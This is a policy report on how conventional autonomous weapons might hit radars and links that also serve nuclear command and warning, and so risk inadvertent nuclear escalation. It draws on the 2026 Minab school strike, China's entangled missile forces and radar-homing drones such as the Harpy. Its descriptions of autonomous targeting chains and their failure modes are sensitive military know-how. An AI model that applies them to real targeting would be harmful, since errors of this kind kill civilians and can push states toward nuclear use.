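# Autonomous strikes on nuclear command-and-control links and the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation

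## What nuclear command systems, theatre commands and autonomous weapons are

Nuclear-armed states direct their nuclear forces through a network of sensors, command posts and communication links, some of which also serve their conventional forces. In a conventional war, an opponent may have good military reasons to attack this shared equipment. Leaders who lose it may conclude that the opponent is trying to disable their nuclear deterrent, and may respond by threatening to use nuclear weapons, putting nuclear forces on alert or even launching a nuclear attack. Weapons that choose their own targets make the problem harder because they can hit shared equipment that no person selected as a target.

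Suppose that two nuclear-armed states are fighting a regional war with conventional weapons. One of them, the attacker, wants to clear a path for its aircraft, so its regional commander releases thirty autonomous weapons over a stretch of the defender's coast to find and destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Within the hour, one of the weapons destroys a radar and relay station that handled the region's air-defence data and also fed the network that warns the defender's leaders of a nuclear attack. Part of the warning picture in the capital goes blank. The defender's leaders can't be sure whether anyone at the attacker's headquarters chose that station, though nobody there did.

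### Nuclear command systems and theatre commands

A nuclear command system consists of the sensors, command posts, communication links and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. American writers usually call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and leaders want a second sensor to confirm the first before they believe an alarm. Leaders and their advisers, in fixed or airborne command posts, then decide what the signals mean and whether to respond. Communication links transmit any order to submarines, missile crews and bombers. The crews confirm that the order is genuine, and the leaders find out whether it arrived.

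A nuclear command system must prevent nuclear use as reliably as it permits it. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes the system's purpose as ensuring that the use of nuclear weapons and the ending of operations are properly authorised, while guarding against accidents. If a broken link cuts leaders off from their forces, they therefore cannot send an order or be sure of stopping one.

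An attacker can also gain from hitting the system without paralysing all of it. A state that planned to destroy its opponent's missiles on the ground would benefit from a few minutes' delay in the warning, the decision or the order. For this reason, according to Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, damage that only degrades a nuclear command system can look like the start of a disarming strike. In the hypothetical war, the defender's loss of one station, perhaps out of dozens, may be enough to cause alarm.

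A theatre command, such as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, is the headquarters, sensors and links that run military operations in one region. Its daily work is mostly conventional. It tracks the opponent's aircraft and ships, assesses which air defences still work, and decides what to strike the next day. Autonomous weapons also enter a war at this level, because US policy requires combatant commanders, including the heads of the regional commands, to build such weapons into their operational planning.

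A dual-use system is a sensor, link or command post that serves both conventional and nuclear operations. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, uses "entanglement" to describe nuclear command systems that are dual-use, exposed to non-nuclear attack, or both. The attacker's theatre command may
 see the coastal station as one radar among many, while the defender's leaders would rely on it partly to learn that a nuclear war had begun.

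### What makes a weapon autonomous

"Autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, a gap that Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers critical as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons. The most useful definition for this report comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which reserves the term for weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". In this report, an autonomous strike system is a weapon or group of weapons that meets this definition.

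Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can proceed without an operator once activated, even if an operator is watching and can call it off. It does not have to be unsupervised or sophisticated, although people often take both to be essential. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses "autonomous" mainly for systems that follow hand-written if-then rules, which militaries have used for decades and which require no machine learning.

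The U.S. Department of Defense sets a fairly demanding standard for when a human has selected a target. An operator may select a single object or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. The commander in the hypothetical war named a class, radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, and left the weapons to find its members, which makes the weapons autonomous by this standard. Such an order is dangerous because two radars of the same model can feed different networks, and the order does not distinguish between them.

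A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a remote operator controls it and decides what it will fire at. Some weapon systems have both autonomous and non-autonomous modes, so observers may be unable to tell from an aircraft's appearance or wreckage whether a person or the system chose the target.

Homing weapons are harder to classify. A missile that locks on to its target after launch also steers itself without further human help, but the directive classes such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous. This applies only if the crew use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker, once it switches on, will find only the target the operator chose. The classification therefore depends on how a weapon is used as well as how it is built. If a crew launched the same missile into a wide area with no particular target in mind, the seeker would be selecting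 the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon system may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and present them to an operator, provided the operator decides which to strike. That distinction is less clear in practice, because an officer who approves a long list quickly may add very little. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine instead of using their own judgment. A strike that software recommended and a tired officer approved would do the defender the same harm as an autonomous one. But a person would at least have seen the station on a screen before the weapon was launched, and so had a chance to ask what else the station did.

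American policy does not forbid weapons that remove this chance. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no rule requires a human to be "in the loop" for every strike, although Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite one. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise when setting the area, time limit and class of target.

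Even that wording may change. President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026, in a memorandum that Gallego (2026), a US senator, challenged a week later in a letter to the defence secretary. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the update is due within 90 days and is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operational capability, though Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. Despite the command's name, its mission statement covers "unmanned capabilities" in general, a category that includes remotely piloted aircraft.

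### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

The idea that ordinary military operations could push a war toward nuclear use without anyone wanting it owes most to the political scientist Barry Posen. His *Inadvertent Nuclear War* (1982) examined a hypothetical war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. NATO aircraft would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars, and NATO navies would have hunted Soviet submarines in the Arctic, including some that carried nuclear missiles. Each operation made sense in conventional terms, but together they might have damaged the Soviet warning system and shrunk the force Moscow could retaliate with, giving Soviet leaders reason to fear an American first strike. They might then have thought it safer to use nuclear weapons early.

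A decade later, Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, extended the argument using organisation theory and a detailed study of the two alliances' forces. The book treats such escalation as something that naturally accompanies conventional war, distinct from both accident and a deliberate preference for using nuclear weapons. No war ever tested the claim about Europe, so it is unknown how leaders would have responded to the pressures it describes. The Pentagon has since accepted a version of the argument for China. Its 2019 report on Chinese military power, quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, warned that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles "could inadvertently degrade" Chinese nuclear command and control.

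Horowitz and colleagues apply the distinction between accidental and inadvertent escalation to single acts. In accidental escalation, a state commits an escalatory act it did not intend, because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces. In inadvertent escalation, the state intends the act but does not know that it crosses the opponent's red line.

History has examples of both. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. In late 1950, by contrast, United Nations forces drove north through Korea entirely on purpose. American leaders had considered the possibility that China would intervene and had dismissed it, and China sent in its army. (Horowitz and colleagues hold that accidents between states have often raised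 tensions but have not led to escalation. The London raid suggests that this is too strong, at least for a war already under way.)

The strike on the station could be accidental or inadvertent. Suppose the station's radar did not guide missiles, but the weapon's classifier, the software that sorts sensor readings into types of object, mistook it for one that did. The strike is then an accident, because the commander never ordered an attack on that type of target. The strike is inadvertent if the radar was the type the commander had specified and the weapon worked as designed, but the commander did not know that the station also served the defender's nuclear warning network. This second case fits what Acton calls an incidental attack, one that is aimed at conventional operations but also weakens nuclear ones.

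For autonomous weapons, the question is therefore whether the object belonged to the class that the commander ordered them to attack. A commander's knowledge may also be partial. One who had heard that the station played some nuclear role, but thought its loss would matter little to the defender, would still be crossing a threshold without knowing it.

Better engineering helps with only one of these two kinds of strike. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, designers are expected to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. A strike on a misclassified station clearly counts. A strike on a correctly classified one probably does not, since the commander intended to destroy radars of that type, and a weapon could pass every accuracy test and still hit it. Both kinds belong to the subject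 because the defender's leaders see a dead radar in either case and cannot check the classifier's log or know what the commander intended.

### From the strike to nuclear pressure

Several things have to happen before a strike of this kind could lead to nuclear use. A state must run part of its nuclear command system on equipment that its theatre forces also use, or place part of that system within reach of conventional weapons. An opponent must send autonomous weapons into the same area, and one of them must hit that equipment, either by mistake or because the attacker did not know its nuclear role. The damage must be large enough for the defender's leaders to notice a loss of warning time, coverage or contact with their forces. They must then judge, quickly and with poor information, whether the attack on that equipment was deliberate. If they decide that it was, or cannot rule it out,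 they come under pressure to threaten nuclear use, raise the alert level, disperse their missiles or, at the extreme, fire them. Acton sorts the reasons for these responses into several distinct pathways. The attacker then has to interpret the defender's moves. The sequence can stop at any of these points, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. Nobody can measure its probability, because no state has ever used nuclear weapons in response to such a strike.

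### Why this differs from AI control of nuclear launch

Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons tends to focus on a different danger, that a government might let a machine decide to launch. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) found a broad consensus against this among nuclear experts and nuclear-armed states, but called it fragile. Governments have since reinforced it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep human control over nuclear weapons, which *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* takes as a sign that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. In February 2026, the Pentagon repeated that a human remains in the loop on every decision about whether to use nuclear weapons.

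The hypothetical war is compatible with all of these promises. The autonomous weapons in it carry conventional warheads, and humans make every nuclear decision on both sides, but they do so with some of their warning information missing and no reliable explanation of why. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues similarly about AI in general that governments are unlikely to delegate a launch, but that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines can make people more likely to choose one.

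Other routes from AI to nuclear war are similar to this one. Johnson imagines a "flash war" over Taiwan in which neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. The danger comes from rival advisory programs in Washington and Beijing, each of which classifies the other side's moves as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first. Horowitz and colleagues consider conventional autonomous systems that might shadow or attack nuclear-armed submarines, and machine learning that might help locate mobile missiles. A state that used such tools to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces would be doing so deliberately, and the opponent would be right to think its deterrent was under attack.

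## Which theatre systems also serve nuclear forces

The coastal station in the hypothetical war was both dual-use and within range of conventional weapons. Acton counts either property as entanglement. A transmitter that sends only nuclear orders is entangled if a cruise missile or a hacker can reach it, and a warning satellite that also helps conventional missile defences is entangled even if no opponent can yet hit it. An incidental attack requires both properties, because the opponent must have both a conventional reason to strike and the means to do it.

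Bahney and Péczeli (2021), in *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, use a wider definition that includes missiles and aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and nuclear and conventional forces that share a base. They consider these lesser dangers because the major powers have lived with both for decades without nuclear escalation. They think the main risk comes from threats to shared command and warning systems.

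Acton attributes the growth of entanglement to four trends. First, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and accurate conventional missiles have improved. Second, nuclear command systems have become easier to damage, because digital equipment is open to interference and the United States cut spare capacity after the Cold War to save money. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, found too little public information to judge whether Russia and China made similar cuts. Third, nuclear forces have come to rely more on dual-use equipment. Fourth, American, Russian and Chinese plans for conventional war increasingly emphasize attacking the opponent's sensors and links.

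Militaries rely on dual-use sensors more than they did during the Cold War. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the radars, satellites and hydrophones that the superpowers used to watch each other's nuclear forces had almost no other use. There were exceptions, such as the Soviet air-defence radars in Posen's study, which were useful in a conventional war as well as a nuclear one. But a commander planning a conventional campaign had less reason to attack a missile-warning sensor than one has today.

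A sensor can become dual-use without being modified. Acton's example is the conventional boost-glide weapon, which is launched by a rocket and then glides to its target at very high speed. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best existing means of detecting its launch. If the United States deployed such weapons, Russian and possibly Chinese early-warning satellites would gain a role in conventional fighting that they had not had before, and Washington would have a new reason to attack them.

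### The types of shared system

Early-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. They are meant to give leaders the first sign of a nuclear missile attack. The sensors also detect conventional ballistic missiles, so the same satellites can alert missile defences in a regional war. American warning satellites serve both purposes and also collect intelligence. Their data go to regional forces as well as to headquarters in the United States. Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* describes direct data streams to theatre command posts, which process the data locally.

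Early-warning radars detect a missile later in its flight. They can also track satellites, which gives them a conventional role in any war that extends into space. Russia's radars could help it attack American satellites, so Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, expect that the United States might attack the radars to protect its satellites. Early-warning radars play a smaller part in regional missile defence. In 2019 Acton judged that only one American radar of this type, in Britain, was likely to matter much against conventional ballistic missiles, though longer-range missiles would involve more of them.

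A state that loses a warning satellite gets minutes less notice of an attack, and losing a radar may leave it unable to see a whole direction of approach. Either loss can also remove its main protection against false alarms. The United States requires confirmation from a second, different kind of source before retaliating, a rule known as dual phenomenology. The two sources are mainly infrared satellites and radars (Richter and Tom, 2026, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*). A fault or natural event that misleads an infrared sensor is unlikely to mislead a radar at the same moment. Without the radar, nobody can check the satellite's alarm in this way, whether it is false or real.

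Russia has a similar overlap, with the worrying exception that the destruction of its ground radars could substitute for confirmation of an attack. According to the Russian contributors to *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), the loss of warning satellites might lead Moscow to begin preparing its intercontinental missiles for launch. It would probably wait to launch them until ground radars had confirmed an attack or been destroyed.

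Air-defence radars detect aircraft and cruise missiles and guide interceptors towards them. They have a nuclear role when the forces they protect include nuclear weapons, as Acton says of radars in China's air-defence system. Destroying one leaves a missile brigade open to the next air raid, but the brigade can still fire, and news of an intercontinental launch is not delayed. Richter and Tom found that Chinese military writings treat the detection of cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as a matter for air and missile defence, not as a basis for launching nuclear weapons. If this is right, the loss of a typical Chinese air-defence radar would expose nuclear forces to air attack but would not deprive leaders of the warning they would use to decide on a nuclear launch. Losing the hypothetical station would be worse, because its data also went to the nuclear warning network.

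How much exposure matters depends on where the nuclear forces are. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues) reports that China's three new fields of missile silos lie deep inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. Gaps in coastal air defence would presumably matter more for mobile missile units farther east.

Regional headquarters are harder to classify, because their nuclear work is mostly administrative until a crisis. The Chinese Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, has six regional commands for missile operations, called bases. Each runs six to eight brigades, and some run both nuclear and conventional ones. Each base also has a unit that stores, manages and transports the nuclear warheads assigned to its brigades. At a late stage of alert, designated base commanders gain the authority to launch once a formal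 order arrives from the Central Military Commission, the top military body in Beijing. An attacker who destroyed such a headquarters to stop conventional missile fire might therefore also delay warhead movements or nuclear orders. The American arrangement looks more forgiving in one respect, because warning data reach central systems as well as theatre command posts. Losing a theatre post would not by itself cut Washington off from that data.

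Communication satellites, ground transmitters and relay aircraft connect headquarters with forces in the field. Some of the satellites that might be attacked in a conventional war also help leaders reach missile submarines at sea and bombers on patrol. Aircraft can serve as a backup if satellites or transmitters fail. In 2019, Acton rated airborne systems the least vulnerable communication links, but warned that very fast, long-range interceptors could endanger them. If a link breaks, a crew that hears nothing may not know whether its leaders have no message to send or are unable to send one.

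A missile unit with both conventional and nuclear warheads is a weapon, not a command system, but it depends on shared links. The main example is China's DF-26, a road-mobile ballistic missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach Guam. It can attack bases or ships with conventional warheads or deliver a nuclear one. Bahney and Péczeli infer that it must have communications for both theatre and strategic use. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 300 launchers in eight brigades and has assigned perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to them, so most of the launchers probably have conventional missions. An attacker who destroys a launcher certainly removes some conventional firepower and may also remove part of China's nuclear force, depending on which launcher it was.

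### Six countries compared

The table shows what is publicly known about which theatre systems also serve nuclear forces in six nuclear-armed states. The information on weapons comes mainly from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) and from Bahney and Péczeli.

| Country | Shared sensors, links and headquarters | Weapons that can carry either kind of warhead |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Warning satellites and radars that also support conventional missile defence; data streams to theatre commands | Bombers and fighter aircraft |
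| Russia | Warning radars that also track objects in space; shared communications are plausible but undisclosed | Iskander, Kalibr and Oreshnik missiles; bombers and fighters |
| China | Air-defence radars that protect both kinds of force; missile bases that run both kinds of brigade | DF-26 missiles; some bombers |
| Pakistan | Little public detail | Missiles and fighter aircraft |
| India | Little public detail | Missiles and fighter aircraft |
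| North Korea | Little public detail | Short- and medium-range missiles |

The United States has the fullest entry because it discloses the most, but it may not have the most systems that serve both theatre and nuclear forces. The evidence on China is thinner than the literature sometimes implies. In September 2018, Acton and colleagues wrote that Russia's system certainly contained dual-use parts and that China's "may also". A month later Acton, writing alone, thought that both almost certainly did.

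The public record on Pakistan, India and North Korea is mostly about weapons. All three, like Russia and China, field missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. These missiles make it likely, but do not prove, that nuclear and conventional forces also share some crews, vehicles and communications. There is some evidence that Pakistan's nuclear and conventional forces share bases too. Kristensen and Korda report that Indian conventional strikes in May 2025 hit air and missile bases assessed to have nuclear missions. Acton considered it highly likely that the risks of entanglement exist between any two nuclear-armed opponents, but said he had not researched how severe they were outside the American rivalries with Russia and China.

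### How far Chinese missile units share command

Analysts have argued most about China, because its regional missile force is large and mostly conventional but includes some nuclear weapons. Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that an American conventional campaign could threaten enough of China's nuclear force to make Beijing consider limited nuclear use. That risk depends partly on whether strikes on conventional missile units would also damage nuclear ones. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found Chinese strategists much less worried about escalation than their American counterparts. Cunningham and Fravel suggested that one reason for the difference may be a Western belief that China keeps its nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places.

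In the Chinese chapter of *Entanglement*, Tong Zhao and Li Bin regard the risk as real and growing, but they think China's policy choices make it somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe.

The evidence that China separates nuclear from conventional command is strongest at the highest levels. The China Story's *China's Missile Forces* describes the land-based missile force as "moderately entangled" and finds signs of separate lines of command for nuclear and conventional missiles. China has always concentrated control of nuclear operations in its top civilian leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*. It also appears to store nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. Kristensen and colleagues argue that Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, makes him unlikely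 to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

Nuclear and conventional forces are harder to keep apart in the field. The China Story notes that mobile launchers may travel far from their garrisons and end up close to units from other brigades. Kristensen and Korda, who cite David Logan's *Are They Reading Schelling in Beijing?* (2023) on this problem, note that it can arise wherever nuclear and conventional forces share a base or an area of operations, perhaps unintentionally. Separate command lines would not help an attacker tell apart two similar launchers in the same area.

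China's DF-26 appears to have completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role, and one of its brigades reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions. Some sources claim that crews can switch between warheads quickly, possibly even when the missile is already on its launch vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because a nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and personnel. China displayed a conventional version, the DF-26D, at a parade in September 2025, which may mean that it builds separate nuclear and conventional variants. That would make rapid switching less of a concern, but an attacker would still have to tell the variants apart from a distance.

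The evidence suggests that China commands its nuclear and conventional missile forces separately at the top but mixes them to some extent in the field. If so, an American attack on the conventional missiles would be more likely to hit a nuclear unit, or a communications link that such a unit was using, than to cut Beijing's line to its nuclear brigades. This is only moderately reassuring, and it may not last, because Chinese military writings envisage closer integration of nuclear and conventional strike forces.

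### China's early-warning posture

China's warning sensors matter more as it prepares to act on their alerts. The US Department of Defense's latest assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), concludes that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike". This means launching missiles in retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars, which can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, can probably confirm the alert. The Pentagon also reports that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024 and has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos.

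Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, interprets this as evidence of a system much like those of the United States and Russia, in which two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack before any launch. Richter and Tom accept that China has the equipment for such a rule but doubt that it has adopted one. Chinese researchers prioritize speed, and many want software to fuse data from several sensors into a single assessment. An officer who receives only that assessment may not be able to tell whether two independent sensors detected the missile, or whether one did and the software inferred the rest. Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy around the system prevents high confidence either way.

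Their doubt seems justified. The Pentagon says only that the radars can probably corroborate an alert from the satellites, not that Chinese leaders must wait for that corroboration before ordering a launch. A fused system can keep working when one sensor fails, so the loss of a single radar in a strike might cause less immediate alarm. But a later alarm might then rest on a single type of sensor without the leadership knowing.

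It is also uncertain how far China has moved towards this posture. Kristensen and colleagues caution that new silos and warning satellites do not prove a formal change, since China could use them to protect its forces in a crisis without planning to launch on warning alone. In 2019 Acton thought China was more likely to adopt such a posture temporarily, during a crisis, than to maintain it every day. Even a temporary posture would be a problem in the hypothetical war, because China would depend most on its warning sensors just as conventional weapons began to hit them. *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), a report to the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, named both entanglement and false alarms under a launch-on-warning posture as risks of nuclear escalation.

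### Why states share these systems

States usually share systems between nuclear and conventional forces because one system costs less than two. Bahney and Péczeli write that the United States has mixed nuclear and conventional systems to make its forces more effective and flexible at lower cost. The Soviet Union put nuclear and general-purpose forces on the same bases for economic and administrative reasons, and Russia has continued the practice. Kristensen and Korda write that a state that builds one type of missile for both nuclear and conventional warheads may not need to pay for two.

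Separating nuclear and conventional systems would involve trade-offs in cost and capability. A satellite that can see a conventional missile heading for an airbase is useful to the people there, and withholding its data because it also has a nuclear role would be hard to justify. The United States has come to rely on a fairly small number of very capable satellites and radars, and in 2018 Acton saw little interest in the Pentagon in rethinking this.

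Another reason for sharing is that it may deter attacks. An opponent may leave a conventional missile base alone if it knows that striking the base could damage nuclear forces. Zhao and Li say that China did not mix its forces for this purpose, but is now discovering the benefit and is reluctant to give it up. Separating the forces could also be difficult for the Rocket Force as an organisation, and for Russia the main obstacle is probably money. Deterrence therefore seems to better explain why a state keeps shared systems than why it adopted them. This matters because a state that mixed its forces for convenience may never have worked out which conventional losses would damage its nuclear command system.

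### Why an attacker often cannot tell

Sharing systems between theatre and nuclear forces can deter an attack only if the opponent knows about it, but governments conceal much of how their nuclear command systems work. China has never published the size of its arsenal or much about its supporting infrastructure. An attacker must rely on intelligence, and a target's most visible features may reveal little about its nuclear role. Satellite images can show a radar's size and the direction it faces, but are much less likely to show where its data go or which messages pass through a relay station.

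Several Chinese ballistic missiles have nuclear and conventional variants that look alike, and Acton and colleagues warn that the United States might attack the nuclear ones by mistake. If Russia put bombers in the air to protect them from attack, the United States might also think they were on a conventional mission. Even when an attacker correctly identifies a conventional command link, a strike on it can damage a nuclear link beside it.

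An attacker cannot safely rely on what the opponent says either. Bahney and Péczeli write that major powers want rivals to believe that attacking a shared base would risk nuclear escalation, but also want the freedom not to escalate in an actual crisis. A government therefore has a motive to exaggerate how much its nuclear and conventional forces share, so an attacker has reason to dismiss even an honest warning as a bluff.

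## How an autonomous weapon comes to hit such a system by mistake

An attacker who does not know that a radar also feeds a nuclear warning network cannot program a weapon to avoid it. An autonomous weapon can also hit a nuclear system by mistake because of old data, faulty target recognition, a broken radio link, an opponent's deception, or a nuclear command cable that runs beside the intended target.

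### From target data to impact

In the hypothetical war, the attacker's intelligence staff compiled the target data long before launch. This data consists of coordinates and a description in a database for a fixed site, while a search requires either an emitter library, a file of the signals that different types of radar transmit, or a set of images used to train software to recognize radars. The regional commander then set a search area and a time limit.

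Over the coast, each weapon's sensor detected possible targets, and its software classified them by comparing them with the library or the images. An engagement rule then determined whether the weapon would attack. The rule might require a close match and a position inside the search area. It might also exclude anything on the no-strike list, which names objects that forces may not attack or may attack only with high-level approval. When an object met the conditions, the weapon dived and exploded, damaging the object and whatever stood near it.

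Errors can enter at each of these steps. The database may describe a building as it was ten years ago. The emitter library may identify a radar's type correctly but contain nothing about who receives the radar's data. The classifier may confuse two objects, either because of its own weakness or because the opponent has fooled it. The engagement rule may send the weapon to a different target when the weapon loses contact with its operator. Even a weapon that hits its intended target may cut an unmapped cable.

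Few publicly documented weapons complete this whole sequence without a person. *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, examined more than 35 videos that the US military released during the 2026 war with Iran. American drones helped destroy at least three radars and many missile launchers, but most of the footage appears to come from large drones such as the MQ-9, which remote crews fly. Typically a drone tracked the target, and often marked it with a laser, before a guided weapon hit it. The Harop drones that Azerbaijan used against Armenian air defences in 2020 also send video to an operator, who can choose the target or call off the attack.

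Militaries have a strong reason to reduce this human role. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that autonomy is especially valuable in electronic warfare, where an opponent may disrupt the link between operator and weapon. So far, though, most of the evidence on how these errors happen comes from strikes and near misses in which people made the final decision.

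### Stale target data and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. The intended target was a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base, which had once included the school building.

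*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017, long before the strike. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool that did not feed the official target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, the military reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

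Officers at US Central Command, the theatre command for the Middle East, then set the missiles' coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the preliminary findings in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). They were working very fast. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. A command can ask for an extra check on the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder found it unclear whether anyone did. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and Erfan writes that no official responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

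The role of AI is harder to establish. The command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps officers assemble target lists. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Work that had taken staff hours now took minutes. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

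Accounts of the cause conflict. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site, although the retired general David Petraeus believed that a person made the final decision. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed "human error in wartime", a remark that the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* repeats. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that commanders had delayed ordering a standard intelligence review for months, and by late November the Pentagon had still published no findings from the official inquiry. There is strong evidence that old data caused the strike, but the evidence about Maven's role is incomplete.

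People approved the target at Minab, and the missiles flew to preset coordinates. An autonomous weapon that took its target from the same database would have attacked the same building. The official database missed a school whose football pitch had been visible from space for about eight years. It seems much less likely to record the hidden nuclear role of a dual-use radar station.

Old data has also led the United States to hit the property of a nuclear-armed state. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American planners meant to bomb a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. They had marked the agency in the wrong place on the map, and their databases still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address. The bombs hit the embassy and killed three Chinese citizens.

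### Weapons that home on radar signals

A radar-hunting weapon can make this kind of mistake without being given coordinates for its target. The best-known such weapon is the Harpy, a small propeller-driven drone with a built-in warhead, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed to destroy air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, which means it circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel has exported the Harpy to several countries, including China and India.

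A crew programs a search area into the Harpy and launches it from a truck. The drone flies to the area and circles, for hours if necessary, while a passive receiver searches for radar transmissions. Each type of radar has its own frequency range, pulse length and pulse spacing. The Harpy's software compares these features of a detected signal with the radar types in its emitter library. If the signal matches one, the drone dives towards the source and explodes. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone can break off the dive and resume its search. No operator approves the attack, so the Harpy is an autonomous strike system by the Pentagon's definition.

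A conventional anti-radar missile also homes in on radar signals, but a pilot usually fires it at a particular radar that the aircraft has already detected. With the Harpy, the crew chooses only an area and the types of radar to attack.

A radar's signal can be used to learn a good deal about the transmitter, but not who receives the radar's data. If a state buys fifty air-defence radars of one model and connects one of them to its nuclear warning network, all fifty transmit the same kind of pulses, and the Harpy would attack any of them. The Harpy's designers could exclude the connected radar's location if they knew about its nuclear role, but a mobile radar may have moved since anyone last checked. An inadvertent strike on the hypothetical station would be this kind of mistake.

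### Images, lost links and deception

Weapons that find targets with a camera have the opposite problem, because their software may misidentify the type of object. A classifier learns from labelled pictures and assigns a new object to the category it most resembles. Camouflage netting, snow, smoke or an unfamiliar antenna can make the object look unlike anything in the training pictures, but the software may still return a category, sometimes with high confidence. Specialists call such software brittle because it works well in conditions close to its training but can fail abruptly outside them. A weapon looking for a missile-guidance radar could therefore mistakenly attack a satellite ground station.

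An operator monitoring the weapon may catch such an error, but only while the link works. Designers must therefore decide in advance what the weapon will do if it loses contact. It can fly home, circle until the link returns, destroy itself, continue to the assigned target or switch to a secondary one. A secondary target may be a specific object a person picked before launch. Newer Tomahawks, for instance, can store alternative targets. The secondary target may instead be any object of a listed class that the weapon finds nearby, which makes the risk to dual-use systems much greater.

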